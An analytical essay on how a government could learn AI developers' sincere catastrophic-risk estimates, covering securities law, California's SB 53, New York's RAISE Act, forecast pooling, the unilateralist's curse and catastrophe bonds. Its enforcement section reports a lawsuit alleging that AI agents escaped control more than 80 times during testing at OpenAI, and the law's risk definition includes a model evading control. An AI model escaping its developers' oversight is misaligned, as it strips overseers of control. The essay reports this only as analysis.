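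Malmendier and Tate draw on psychology to explain why executives are especially prone to overestimating their chances. People do this when they think they control the outcome, are deeply committed to success, and find it hard to compare their performance with anyone else's. A chief executive who has chosen a project, tied his fortune to it and has few similar projects to compare it with meets all three conditions, as does the head of a company building a new kind of AI.

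But neither study shows that the incentives caused the beliefs. People who were already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to go into securitisation, just as people who see little danger in AI may be more likely to run AI companies. Cheng and colleagues say their tests cannot distinguish between the possible reasons the managers missed the crash. They also acknowledge that someone who used all the available information sensibly might have missed it too.

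An experiment could separate the effect of incentives from that of selection. A regulator could randomly assign evaluators to work for the developer or the government, then give them all the same evidence about a model. Each would make a confidential forecast of catastrophic risk and earn more for accuracy. If the developer's evaluators gave lower forecasts even though the company couldn't see them, their position probably influenced what they believed. This would show that the effect exists, but not how large it is for a founder who has spent ten years on a company.

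The government could test a developer for motivated belief by comparing the developer's forecasts about its own models with its forecasts about rivals' models, on questions that don't affect anyone's fee. Suppose the developer gives a 5% chance to each of 200 events involving its own models and 200 similar events involving its rivals'. If 24 of the first group happen and ten of the second, its forecasts were accurate for its rivals' models but too optimistic for its own. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 1% of the time. The developer knows more about its own models, so its forecasts about them should have been better. Deliberate underreporting is a less likely explanation when no fee is at stake, though the developer might still want to impress the regulator.

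Such a result would not show how far the developer underestimates the risk of catastrophe, and the fee itself could make wishful thinking worse over time. Because the fee rises with the risk, it gives the developer a new reason to believe the risk is low, and after several years its sincere estimate might fall. If the government then cut the fee for a few months to test for shading, the estimate would hardly move.

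## Internal records and the legal test of an honest opinion

A developer's internal records may show what its staff believed about catastrophe, which scores and changes in the fee cannot show. If a company reports a risk of 0.5% but its forecasters had written down 5%, it has to explain the difference. Courts already use such records to decide whether someone who gave a wrong opinion was also dishonest, and California and New York have put a similar test into their AI laws.

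### The Omnicare case

The leading American case is *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015. Before selling shares to the public, Omnicare, a pharmacy services company, filed a registration statement, the document that describes a company to investors. In it, Omnicare said it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later accused the company of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued it.

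An appeals court sided with the funds. It thought a company could be liable for an opinion that proved false even if the company had believed it, as the law firm Troutman explains in *In Omnicare, Supreme Court Draws Distinction Between Factual Misstatements and Factual Omissions*. That rule would make every honest optimist who turned out to be wrong liable, and the Supreme Court rejected it. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a company can be liable only if it did not sincerely hold the opinion, or if it left out important facts about what it knew or how it had looked into the matter that conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the opinion.

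Suppose an AI developer tells investors, "We believe the chance that our model causes a catastrophe is below 0.5%." The developer is liable by the first route if the people behind that statement believed the chance was 5%. It may be liable by the second if they believed the statement but nobody had tested the model, or if they didn't mention that the model had failed a test. Cleary Gottlieb's *In Omnicare, Supreme Court Clarifies the Scope of Liability* adds that an opinion can contain a false supporting fact, such as "because it passed every safety test" when the model had failed one.

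People can therefore be liable under the second route even if they are sincere. However, investors have to identify the particular facts the company left out, and a company can protect itself by admitting that its opinion is tentative or has little basis. The ruling concerns only registration statements, so it would apply to Anthropic or OpenAI if either sold shares to the public, but not to a developer's answers in a government survey.

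### California's ban on misleading statements

California's SB 53 comes closer to what a survey would need. It prohibits a frontier developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, reproduced in the legal database AGORA). A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The ban seems to cover interviews and survey answers, because it is not limited to published documents.

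The statute exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so a developer's sincere but unreasonable estimate does not qualify. JD Supra's *Omnicare and the "Reasonable Investor" Standard for Statements of Opinion* similarly interprets the Supreme Court's ruling as protecting opinions that a company believed and had a reasonable basis for.

| A developer that reports 0.5% | Omnicare, in a share offering | SB 53 |
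|---|---|---|
| Believes 0.5% after weighing all its test results | Not liable, even if the estimate proves wrong | Exempt |
| Believes 5% | Liable | Not exempt |
| Believes 0.5% because it has dismissed its own bad results | Liable if leaving out those results misled investors | Not exempt if dismissing them was unreasonable |

The last row describes a motivated belief. To act against a developer who holds one, the state would first have to show that the developer's statement was false or misleading, and SB 53 does not define what makes a probability false. Later events would provide little evidence about whether 0.5% was right, so a case would more likely depend on what the developer knew and left out.

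A court also can't easily use the word "reasonable" to settle a disagreement about priors. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study heard the case for concern at length and still rejected it. A judge who called that unreasonable would have to decide that the world does not usually change slowly, or that this doesn't matter. The clause is better suited to a developer that ignored its own evidence than to one that started from a low prior.

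SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also help with weapons of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. A loss of human influence over many years might not fit this definition. A survey that relied on this law would have to ask about the same kind of event.

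The penalties are small compared with the sums in Trout's scheme. Only the Attorney General can seek them, and only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The limit is $1 million per violation, which lawmakers cut from $10 million when they added the good-faith exemption, according to the California Legislature's analysis. If a lie saved a developer $20 million on its fee and the state had a one-in-ten chance of proving it, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million to make the lie unprofitable.

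### New York's version

New York's original RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, used a different test. It prohibited developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in the documents it required, according to the National Law Review. A developer that had convinced itself that a low estimate was right would not have violated this rule, because it would not have known that the estimate was misleading.

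Hochul signed a rewritten version in March 2026. The amending bill, as introduced in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's ban and exception almost word for word. It therefore covers any statement about catastrophic risk, and sincerity alone is no longer enough. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) puts the fines at $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

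The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will be able to write detailed rules, a power that California did not give its agency. In principle, the office could use this power to specify how developers should record and explain their risk estimates. DWT warns that both states' laws are likely targets for the federal government, which wants to limit state regulation of AI.

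### Enforcement so far

California has not announced a penalty under SB 53's honesty clause, as far as public reports show. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaking another part of the law at least three times. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published a framework in May under which it would rate each new model's risk from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no such ratings for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it complies with the law and that a separate framework remains the basis of its safety work.

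On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it broke its internal policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. The two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, with penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court has ruled on either claim.

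OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson also said the company has published detailed and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The dispute shows why internal records matter. The Attorney General's Office says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, a court can compare the company's assurances with a count of incidents, which is much easier than judging a probability. But the office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. By that account, the state sued before seeing what OpenAI's staff were telling one another.

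### Whose belief is the company's?

People in a company can disagree about risk, and SB 53 does not specify whose good faith counts. If only the signer's belief counts, a developer can choose its most optimistic executive to sign the report and keep bad results from that person. But if one employee's fear were enough, almost every large developer would be in violation, because someone there will always be more worried than the official report suggests.

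The Supreme Court considered a small version of this problem in Omnicare. It imagined a company where six senior lawyers approve of a practice and one junior lawyer has doubts. The company can say it believes the practice is lawful without mentioning the junior lawyer, even if he later turns out to be right. By the same reasoning, a developer could omit one researcher's 10% risk estimate when the rest of the safety team is near 0.5%, but it could not safely omit the estimates of most of the team.

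Evan Hubinger's public estimate that the risk of extinction within ten years is above 10% is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic conceals anything. He is one researcher, and the company's chief executive has also given a high figure in public. Jacob Coxon's claim that many executives are more frightened than they tell the press is more relevant to honesty. But before a court could hold that claim against a particular company, it would need to know who said what and when, preferably from written records.

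People who resign in protest are also an unusual sample. If only 2% of a company's 2,000 employees were very worried, those 40 people would be enough for several resignations and an open letter. Employees who think the risk is low have little reason to leave over it or call a journalist.

A government could avoid some of these difficulties by asking for the individual estimates of everyone who assesses the risk. Suppose five assessors give 0.1%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 5% and 10%. The median is 0.5% and the average is 3.2%, so a company asked for a single figure could report the median without anyone lying. For a $100 billion catastrophe, the expected loss is $500 million using the median and $3.2 billion using the average.

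SB 53 already makes it harder for executives to remain ignorant of dangers their employees see. Large developers must let employees who work on serious safety risks report dangers anonymously inside the company, and must normally share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The law also protects these employees from retaliation if they report to the Attorney General and have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a "specific and substantial danger". A general fear that AI will end badly would probably not be specific enough.

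### What each record can show

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Internal forecasts | What named people believed on a certain date | The figure may describe a worst case or a different event |
| Safety reports | Which tests the company ran and what it found | The company chooses the tests and edits the summary |
| Board papers | What directors knew before they approved a model | Managers may have softened the warnings |
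| Whistleblower accounts | Facts that the company left out | The witness may be unusual, or may have seen only part of the evidence |
| Stock-market filings | Which dangers the company thought it should disclose | Lawyers list many dangers to avoid lawsuits, usually without probabilities |
| Evaluators inside the company | Whether the official report matches the work behind it | They may see only what the company shows them, or come to share its outlook |

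Even a direct contradiction between two documents can have an innocent explanation. A team that tries to make a model misbehave may estimate a 5% chance of a serious incident with the safeguards switched off. If the company expects its safeguards to stop nine out of ten such incidents, it should report 0.5%. An investigator has to know what each number refers to before treating the difference as evidence of a lie.

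An evaluator working inside the company could ask at the time. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit such evaluators, and in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order that raises the possibility of placing state-approved verifiers at frontier developers. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that new state laws will require AI auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and bar them from audits in which they have a financial interest. But the laws do not require any developer to be audited. An evaluator may also have less protection than the company's staff, since the legislature removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower rules before passing the bill.

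### The incentive to write nothing down

A developer that wants to avoid contradicting itself can stop recording estimates. A comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on LessWrong, warns that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The ban also gives them a reason to avoid writing down internal forecasts. A lawyer can quote in court a researcher's email that puts the risk at 5% when the company's public figure is 0.5%, but probably can't quote a remark she made over lunch. Managers could also route risk discussions through the company's lawyers, whose advice courts usually treat as confidential.

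Keeping no forecasts would harm safety as well as remove evidence. The company couldn't check later whether its staff had been too optimistic, and its directors might approve a model without seeing how worried the specialists were.

SB 53 partly limits the silence. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model and keep the unredacted versions of published documents for five years. They must also send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. None of these documents has to contain a probability.

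A government that charged an indemnity fee could also require internal records of risk estimates. Before a training run, each assessor would record a dated estimate with reasons, and an outside body would keep a sealed copy. The law could penalise a missing estimate but state that one high figure does not prove the company dishonest. Employees who expect a court to open the file might still write the number that is safest for their employer, and a set of identical 0.5% forecasts would then look like genuine agreement.

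## Setting the fee when developers disagree

Suppose every payment rule and test works, and three developers honestly estimate the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe at 0.01%, 1% and 25%. The government still has to set one fee from these three estimates, and the usual ways of combining them give very different results.

| Method | Combined estimate | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 8.7% | $8.7 billion |
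| Median | 1% | $1 billion |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.7% | $700 million |

To get the geometric mean, the government converts each probability into odds, multiplies the three odds together, takes the cube root and converts the result back. With this method, a step from 1% to 0.01% counts about as much as a step from 1% to 50%, because each changes the odds by a factor of about 100. In an ordinary average, the step down has little effect because it is less than one percentage point.

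### What the pooling literature recommends

A pooling rule combines several forecasts into one, and researchers often judge such rules by three standards. First, if everyone gives the same probability, the pool should give it too. Second, the pooled probability of an event should depend only on the forecasts for that event. Third, pooling before or after everyone sees a new piece of evidence should give the same result. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis, reports that no rule meets all three. Only averages, weighted or unweighted, meet the first two, while the geometric method meets the third.

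The fee can depend on whether the government averages the developers' estimates before or after a test. The same test result moved the optimist from 0.1% to 0.4% and the pessimist from 20% to 50%. If the government averages their estimates after the test, it gets 25%. If it averages their priors and then updates on the result, it gets 31%, which raises the fee for a $100 billion catastrophe by about $6 billion. The geometric method gives 6% either way.

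Taking the geometric mean of the odds has a different flaw, which is that the resulting probabilities may not add up to 100%. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The method then gives each event a probability of 32.5%, so the total is less than 100%. If a government surveyed developers separately about several kinds of disaster, the total probability it calculated could likewise depend on how it had divided up the question.

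The better choice depends on why the forecasters disagree. The essay recommends averaging if one expert is right, the others add nothing, and nobody can tell which one is right. This resembles a dispute about priors, in which the sceptic expects slow change, the pessimist expects a sudden break, and they can't both be right.

Neither method works well if the developers hold separate evidence. Suppose two developers both start with a 1% estimate that the danger is real. Each then sees its own independent test result, which is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Both raise their estimates to 3.9%, so any average of their estimates is also 3.9%. But someone who knew both results would estimate 13.9%. The right estimate can therefore lie outside the range of the developers' forecasts, and the government needs to know their starting estimates to find it.

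*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) cites findings that the average forecast is typically not extreme enough. Forecasters correct for this by pushing the pooled estimate closer to 0% or 100%, which they call extremizing. But a risk of 8.7% would be pushed toward zero, so a government that applied the usual correction would lower the fee, treating three different priors as if they were three separate pieces of reassuring evidence.

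A commenter on the essay notes that the geometric method and the median have both consistently beaten the average on single yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website. This result may not carry over to setting the fee, because Metaculus forecasts can be checked against outcomes and the forecasters have no fee to reduce by changing their answers.

A government that thinks each developer equally likely to be right should base the fee on the average of their estimates, because the expected loss rises in proportion to the probability. The average also protects the fee from very low answers. If the most optimistic developer lowered its estimate from 0.01% to 0.0001%, the $8.7 billion fee based on the average would fall by only $3 million. Under the geometric method, the fee would fall from $700 million to $150 million, and an answer of zero would eliminate it.

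Exaggeration can change the average more than the median. If the most worried developer said 50% instead of 25%, a fee based on the average would almost double to $17 billion. The median would stay at 1%, but it would also stay there if that developer had excellent evidence for 99%.

### The most optimistic developer builds first

All these methods treat the three developers alike, but the developers are not equally likely to build the dangerous system. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies cases in which any one member of a group can go ahead with a project that affects everyone. In 1859, for example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia. Only one had to, and one landowner did, thinking a few would do little harm.

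In their model, each member estimates the project's value with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Suppose the project would do harm equal to a typical error (one standard deviation). One person acting alone would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one member does so is about 50% in a group of four and 82% in a group of ten.

Trout's winner's curse works the same way, but Bostrom and colleagues show that it can occur without greed or bias. Everyone in their model wants what is best for all, and their estimates are right on average. The project goes ahead because the decision depends on the highest estimate, which in a large group is usually too high.

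A developer's sincerity is therefore no reason to charge it less. Suppose the true risk of a $100 billion catastrophe is 1%, and training the model would be worth $300 million to each of five developers. They honestly estimate the risk at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 10%. If each must pay the expected damage implied by its own estimate, only the first goes ahead, and it pays $100 million. The true expected damage is $1 billion, and the government has charged the lowest fee to the developer that underestimated the risk most.

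Some evidence of this kind of selection comes from French founders. In *Financial Contracting With Optimistic Entrepreneurs*, Landier and Thesmar (2006, published 2009) argue that people who doubt their business ideas tend to stay in their jobs, so founders are too optimistic on average even if people in general are not. The effect should be stronger for people who give up better jobs and for ideas that are harder to judge.

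They compared founders' forecasts with their firms' later growth, using surveys of businesses that people had started or taken over in 1994 and 1998. As the theory predicts, forecasts were more optimistic among founders who were better educated, had a new idea, or had started a firm rather than taken one over. The differences were small, and most of the variation in forecast errors was unexplained. Still, the head of a frontier AI company usually has excellent alternatives and a project that is very hard to judge.

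A rational developer could correct for the unilateralist's curse on its own by asking what the project is worth given that everyone else has decided against it. In one version of the model by Bostrom and colleagues, each of four people should go ahead only if their estimate of the project's value is at least one standard deviation above zero. However, this calculation assumes that they share a prior and differ only in their evidence. A developer that considers its rivals' priors too pessimistic will not learn much from their decision to hold back.

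Bostrom and colleagues also suggest a majority vote, which in effect uses the median estimate. They note that if only those capable of the project can vote, the vote may exclude people who chose not to acquire the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. A pool of AI developers would leave out everyone who considered AI too dangerous to build, so it would be too optimistic even if each member answered honestly.

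One objection is that mavericks have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, and that a wider group of voters might have supported him. A developer that has really found a safer method can also show it to the regulator, an option Ellsberg lacked.

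### Three rules for the fee

The government could base each developer's fee on the developer's own estimate of the probability of catastrophe, on a pooled estimate that excludes the developer's own, or on the regulator's prior updated on the developer's evidence. The table applies these rules to three developers that put the probability of a $100 billion catastrophe at 0.01%, 1% and 25%. In this example, the regulator's prior is 2%. The first developer has no test results, the second has a result that is four times as likely if its model is safe than if it is dangerous, and the third has a result that is four times as likely if its model is dangerous than if it is safe.

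| Developer's belief | Fee by its own estimate | Fee by the average of the other two | Fee by the regulator's prior and the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $10 million | $13 billion | $2 billion |
| 1% | $1 billion | $12.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 25% | $25 billion | $0.5 billion | $7.5 billion |

Charging each developer by its own estimate of the risk rewards both optimism and lying. Leaving that estimate out, as Trout prefers, removes the reward for lying. In a small group, however, the most worried developer then oddly pays the least, because only its fee is calculated without the highest estimate.

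Adding independent experts reduces the distortion. If 20 of them gave an average of 5%, the two less worried developers would each pay about $5.7 billion and the most worried one $4.6 billion. Surveying only independent experts would remove the distortion completely, but all developers would then pay the same for a model of the same size. The sample survey question in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) covers any AI trained with a given amount of computing power, so the answers would not distinguish a careful developer from a careless one.

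Using the regulator's prior avoids this because it separates a developer's evidence from the developer's own prior. Pettigrew and Weisberg make a similar distinction in *Geometric Pooling*. When two people pool their estimates geometrically, they also pool their priors, but one of them might want to use only the other's evidence and keep her own prior. They add that asking for the evidence is sometimes easier than asking for all the opinions based on it.

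They also show that a pool can lose evidence. Suppose two people start with the same prior about a coin's bias, and one sees 70 heads in 100 tosses while the other sees 30 heads in another 100. The geometric pool of their beliefs is what one person would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. Together they saw 100 heads in 200 tosses, so the pool reflects the right proportion of heads but only half the evidence.

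The regulator's rule has two weaknesses. First, the third developer in the table could save $5.5 billion by hiding its bad result, so the regulator would need compulsory tests, inspectors or one of the peer-prediction methods that can recover results even when the regulator doesn't know anyone's prior. Second, someone has to choose the prior, because the recovered evidence doesn't determine it.

Even so, it is the most defensible of the three rules. A legislature could set the prior in public, for instance by averaging the estimates of an independent panel, and apply it to every developer. Developers would then need evidence, rather than optimism alone, to get a lower fee, and they would not pay more for being worried.

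### Letting developers choose a contract

A government can also learn about a developer's belief by offering the developer a choice of contracts. Economists call this screening, and Landier and Thesmar found that it can separate optimists from realists in the market for business loans.

In a simple case of the model, an entrepreneur needs €100,000. A good project earns €400,000 in total, and a bad one can still earn €120,000 if somebody switches to a safer plan in time. Lenders think the two outcomes are equally likely. They can offer a long-term loan, on which the entrepreneur repays €100,000 in either case, or a short-term loan, on which the entrepreneur repays €80,000 if the project starts well. If it starts badly, the short-term lender takes it over and collects the €120,000.

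A realist expects to make €160,000 with either loan and prefers the long-term one because it is less risky. An optimist who is sure of success prefers the short-term loan because it is €20,000 cheaper. In Chicago Booth's *The Implications of Optimism*, Landier explains that a contract a realist would accept doesn't sound like a good deal to an optimist. The lenders expect to break even on both loans, so they don't need to know which borrowers are optimists.

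The French data fit this prediction, although the size of the effect is uncertain. In a direct comparison, founders who had been too optimistic used only slightly more short-term credit. When Landier and Thesmar corrected for their imprecise measure, the effect was about ten times larger. The correction assumes that only lasting optimism links founders' later forecast errors to their first loans, an assumption they call a leap of faith.

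An indemnity scheme could offer a similar choice. Suppose an AI accident would cost $10 billion, full cover for a year costs $200 million, and cover with a $5 billion retention costs $50 million. Under the retention, the developer pays the first $5 billion of the loss itself. A developer that cares only about its average cost will compare $200 million with $50 million plus its expected share of the loss.

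| Developer's belief | Full cover | Cover with the retention | Same, if the government can collect only $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $200 million | $75 million | $55 million |
| 5% | $200 million | $300 million | $100 million |

A developer takes the retention if it puts the risk below 3%, so one that believes the risk is 0.5% would take it and one that believes 5% would not. If a developer reports 0.5% to the regulator and then buys full cover, its choice contradicts its report, though a very cautious developer might do this even after reporting honestly. A developer whose low estimate comes from motivated reasoning would still take the retention, because it sincerely believes the estimate.

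The last column shows how the test fails under limited liability. If the government can collect only $1 billion from each developer, neither would pay the other $4 billion of its retention, so both take the cheaper contract. To prevent this, the government would have to ask for the $5 billion in advance as collateral.

But collateral is expensive. If locking up $5 billion costs the developer 2% a year more than the money earns, the retention costs $100 million more and the dividing line falls from 3% to 1%. If the net cost is 3% a year, even a developer that saw no risk would gain nothing from choosing the retention.

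If the government puts the risk at 2%, the retention contract is priced too low. Full cover at $200 million matches the government's expected loss, but the retention contract brings in $50 million against an expected loss of $100 million. The government could charge $100 million for it instead, and the two developers would still choose different contracts.

But the choice would then weaken the remedy for the unilateralist's curse, because a menu reveals an optimist's belief by letting the optimist act on it. An optimist that puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.5% would expect the retention contract to cost it $125 million in total. If its project were worth $150 million, it would go ahead, although the government expects $200 million of damage. Compulsory full cover would have stopped it.

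A smaller retention would do less harm. With a $1 billion retention priced at $180 million, the optimist would save only $15 million by its own estimate, and a developer with $1 billion in assets would need no extra collateral. But pretending would also cost less. A developer that puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% would lose $30 million by taking this contract to look confident, compared with $150 million under the larger retention, and might accept that loss to get a more relaxed regulator.

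Like bets and scoring rules, these contracts can test developers' beliefs only about accidents that the courts and the government would survive. The regulator would have to infer their beliefs about worse accidents.

### Asking investors instead

Reti and Weil's proposal for AI catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers published in January 2026, solves the collateral problem by raising the money from investors. They pay it into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets and uses it to pay for the damage if the disaster occurs. In return, the developer pays the investors a yearly coupon.

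Reti and Weil assume investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year. Because the risk is new and hard to model, they add four to six times that amount to compensate investors for taking it, which brings the coupon to 10–14%. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350–500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years, still far less than the losses the indemnity scheme is meant to cover.

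The coupon would have a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of each developer's safety practices. The trigger could be a court's award of damages, which is accurate but slow, or a measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources. Using total losses across the industry as the trigger would avoid arguments about whose AI was responsible, but would also weaken each developer's reason to be careful.

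A government would have trouble inferring the probability of disaster from the bond's coupon. If the risk were 2%, a 12% coupon would overstate it sixfold. Much of the difference compensates investors for when they would lose money, because a disaster large enough to trigger the bond would probably also make AI shares fall sharply, just when investors could least afford another loss. That compensation can change while the risk stays the same. The part of the coupon that follows the index contains no new information from investors.

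Investors also disagree, and those who see the least danger buy first. Suppose five groups have $250 million each to invest and would accept coupons of 4%, 8%, 12%, 20% and 40%. A $500 million issue sells at 8%, and a $1 billion issue at 20%. The price of a small issue therefore reflects only the most optimistic investors, for the same reason that the first developer to build is likely to be the most optimistic. Pessimists can refuse to buy, but that doesn't affect the price once the issue has sold.

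Reti and Weil suggest that if bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, it would be a sign that developers or regulators had underestimated the risk. That might be so, but investors may also avoid the bonds because they dislike the wording of the trigger or already own too many AI shares.

Comparing developers' bond prices would be more useful than looking at any one price. If two developers issued bonds with the same trigger, size and date, much of the reward for risk would cancel out in the comparison, and a higher coupon for one would suggest that investors considered that developer more dangerous. The regulator could treat this as one more opinion from people who lose money if they are too optimistic, though it too would cover only disasters that people survive.

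### Whether such trades are good for society

A developer that takes a retention and an investor who buys a bond both expect to gain. Economists usually count a voluntary trade as an improvement when both sides expect to profit from it. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, object that this reasoning fails when the two sides trade only because they believe different things.

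Suppose an optimist and a pessimist bet $10 million on whether an AI disaster will happen this year, and each pays a lawyer $100,000 to write the contract. Both expect to win, but at most one of them can be right about the odds, and together they end up $200,000 poorer whatever the true probability is. Brunnermeier and colleagues propose judging a trade by applying the same belief to both sides, and repeating this for each side's belief and every mixture of the two. If the trade makes the group worse off under every one of these beliefs, it is inefficient, even if both sides want it.

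The retention contract looks much like such a bet. The optimist thinks it gains $75 million when it gives up full cover for $100 million and a $5 billion retention. For any given probability of an accident, though, the government loses whatever the developer gains from the switch. If paying $5 billion would bankrupt the developer and put its staff out of work, the switch also has a social cost.

These contracts do more than move money between people who disagree. A catastrophe bond spreads a loss over many investors and pays victims who might otherwise get nothing from a bankrupt company. This is ordinary insurance, which can be worth having whichever side is right about the risk. A developer with its own money at stake also has more reason to prevent accidents, and the regulator can learn something from its choice of contract that the developer might conceal in a survey.

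This reply applies to some trades better than others. A pension fund that owns few AI shares and buys a bond is mostly providing insurance. A hedge fund that buys the bond and bets against technology shares, as Reti and Weil suggest, may do so partly because it thinks other investors have the odds wrong. A regulator should therefore judge the market by how many victims it covers and how much safer developers become, rather than by how much people trade.

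The criterion also can't determine the fee. A project worth $1 billion that might cause a $100 billion catastrophe is a good idea only if the risk is below 1%. If one developer puts the risk at 0.01% and another at 25%, the project is worthwhile under some mixtures of their beliefs but not others, so the criterion can't settle whether it should go ahead. The government still has to choose a probability and defend it to people who honestly believe a different one.
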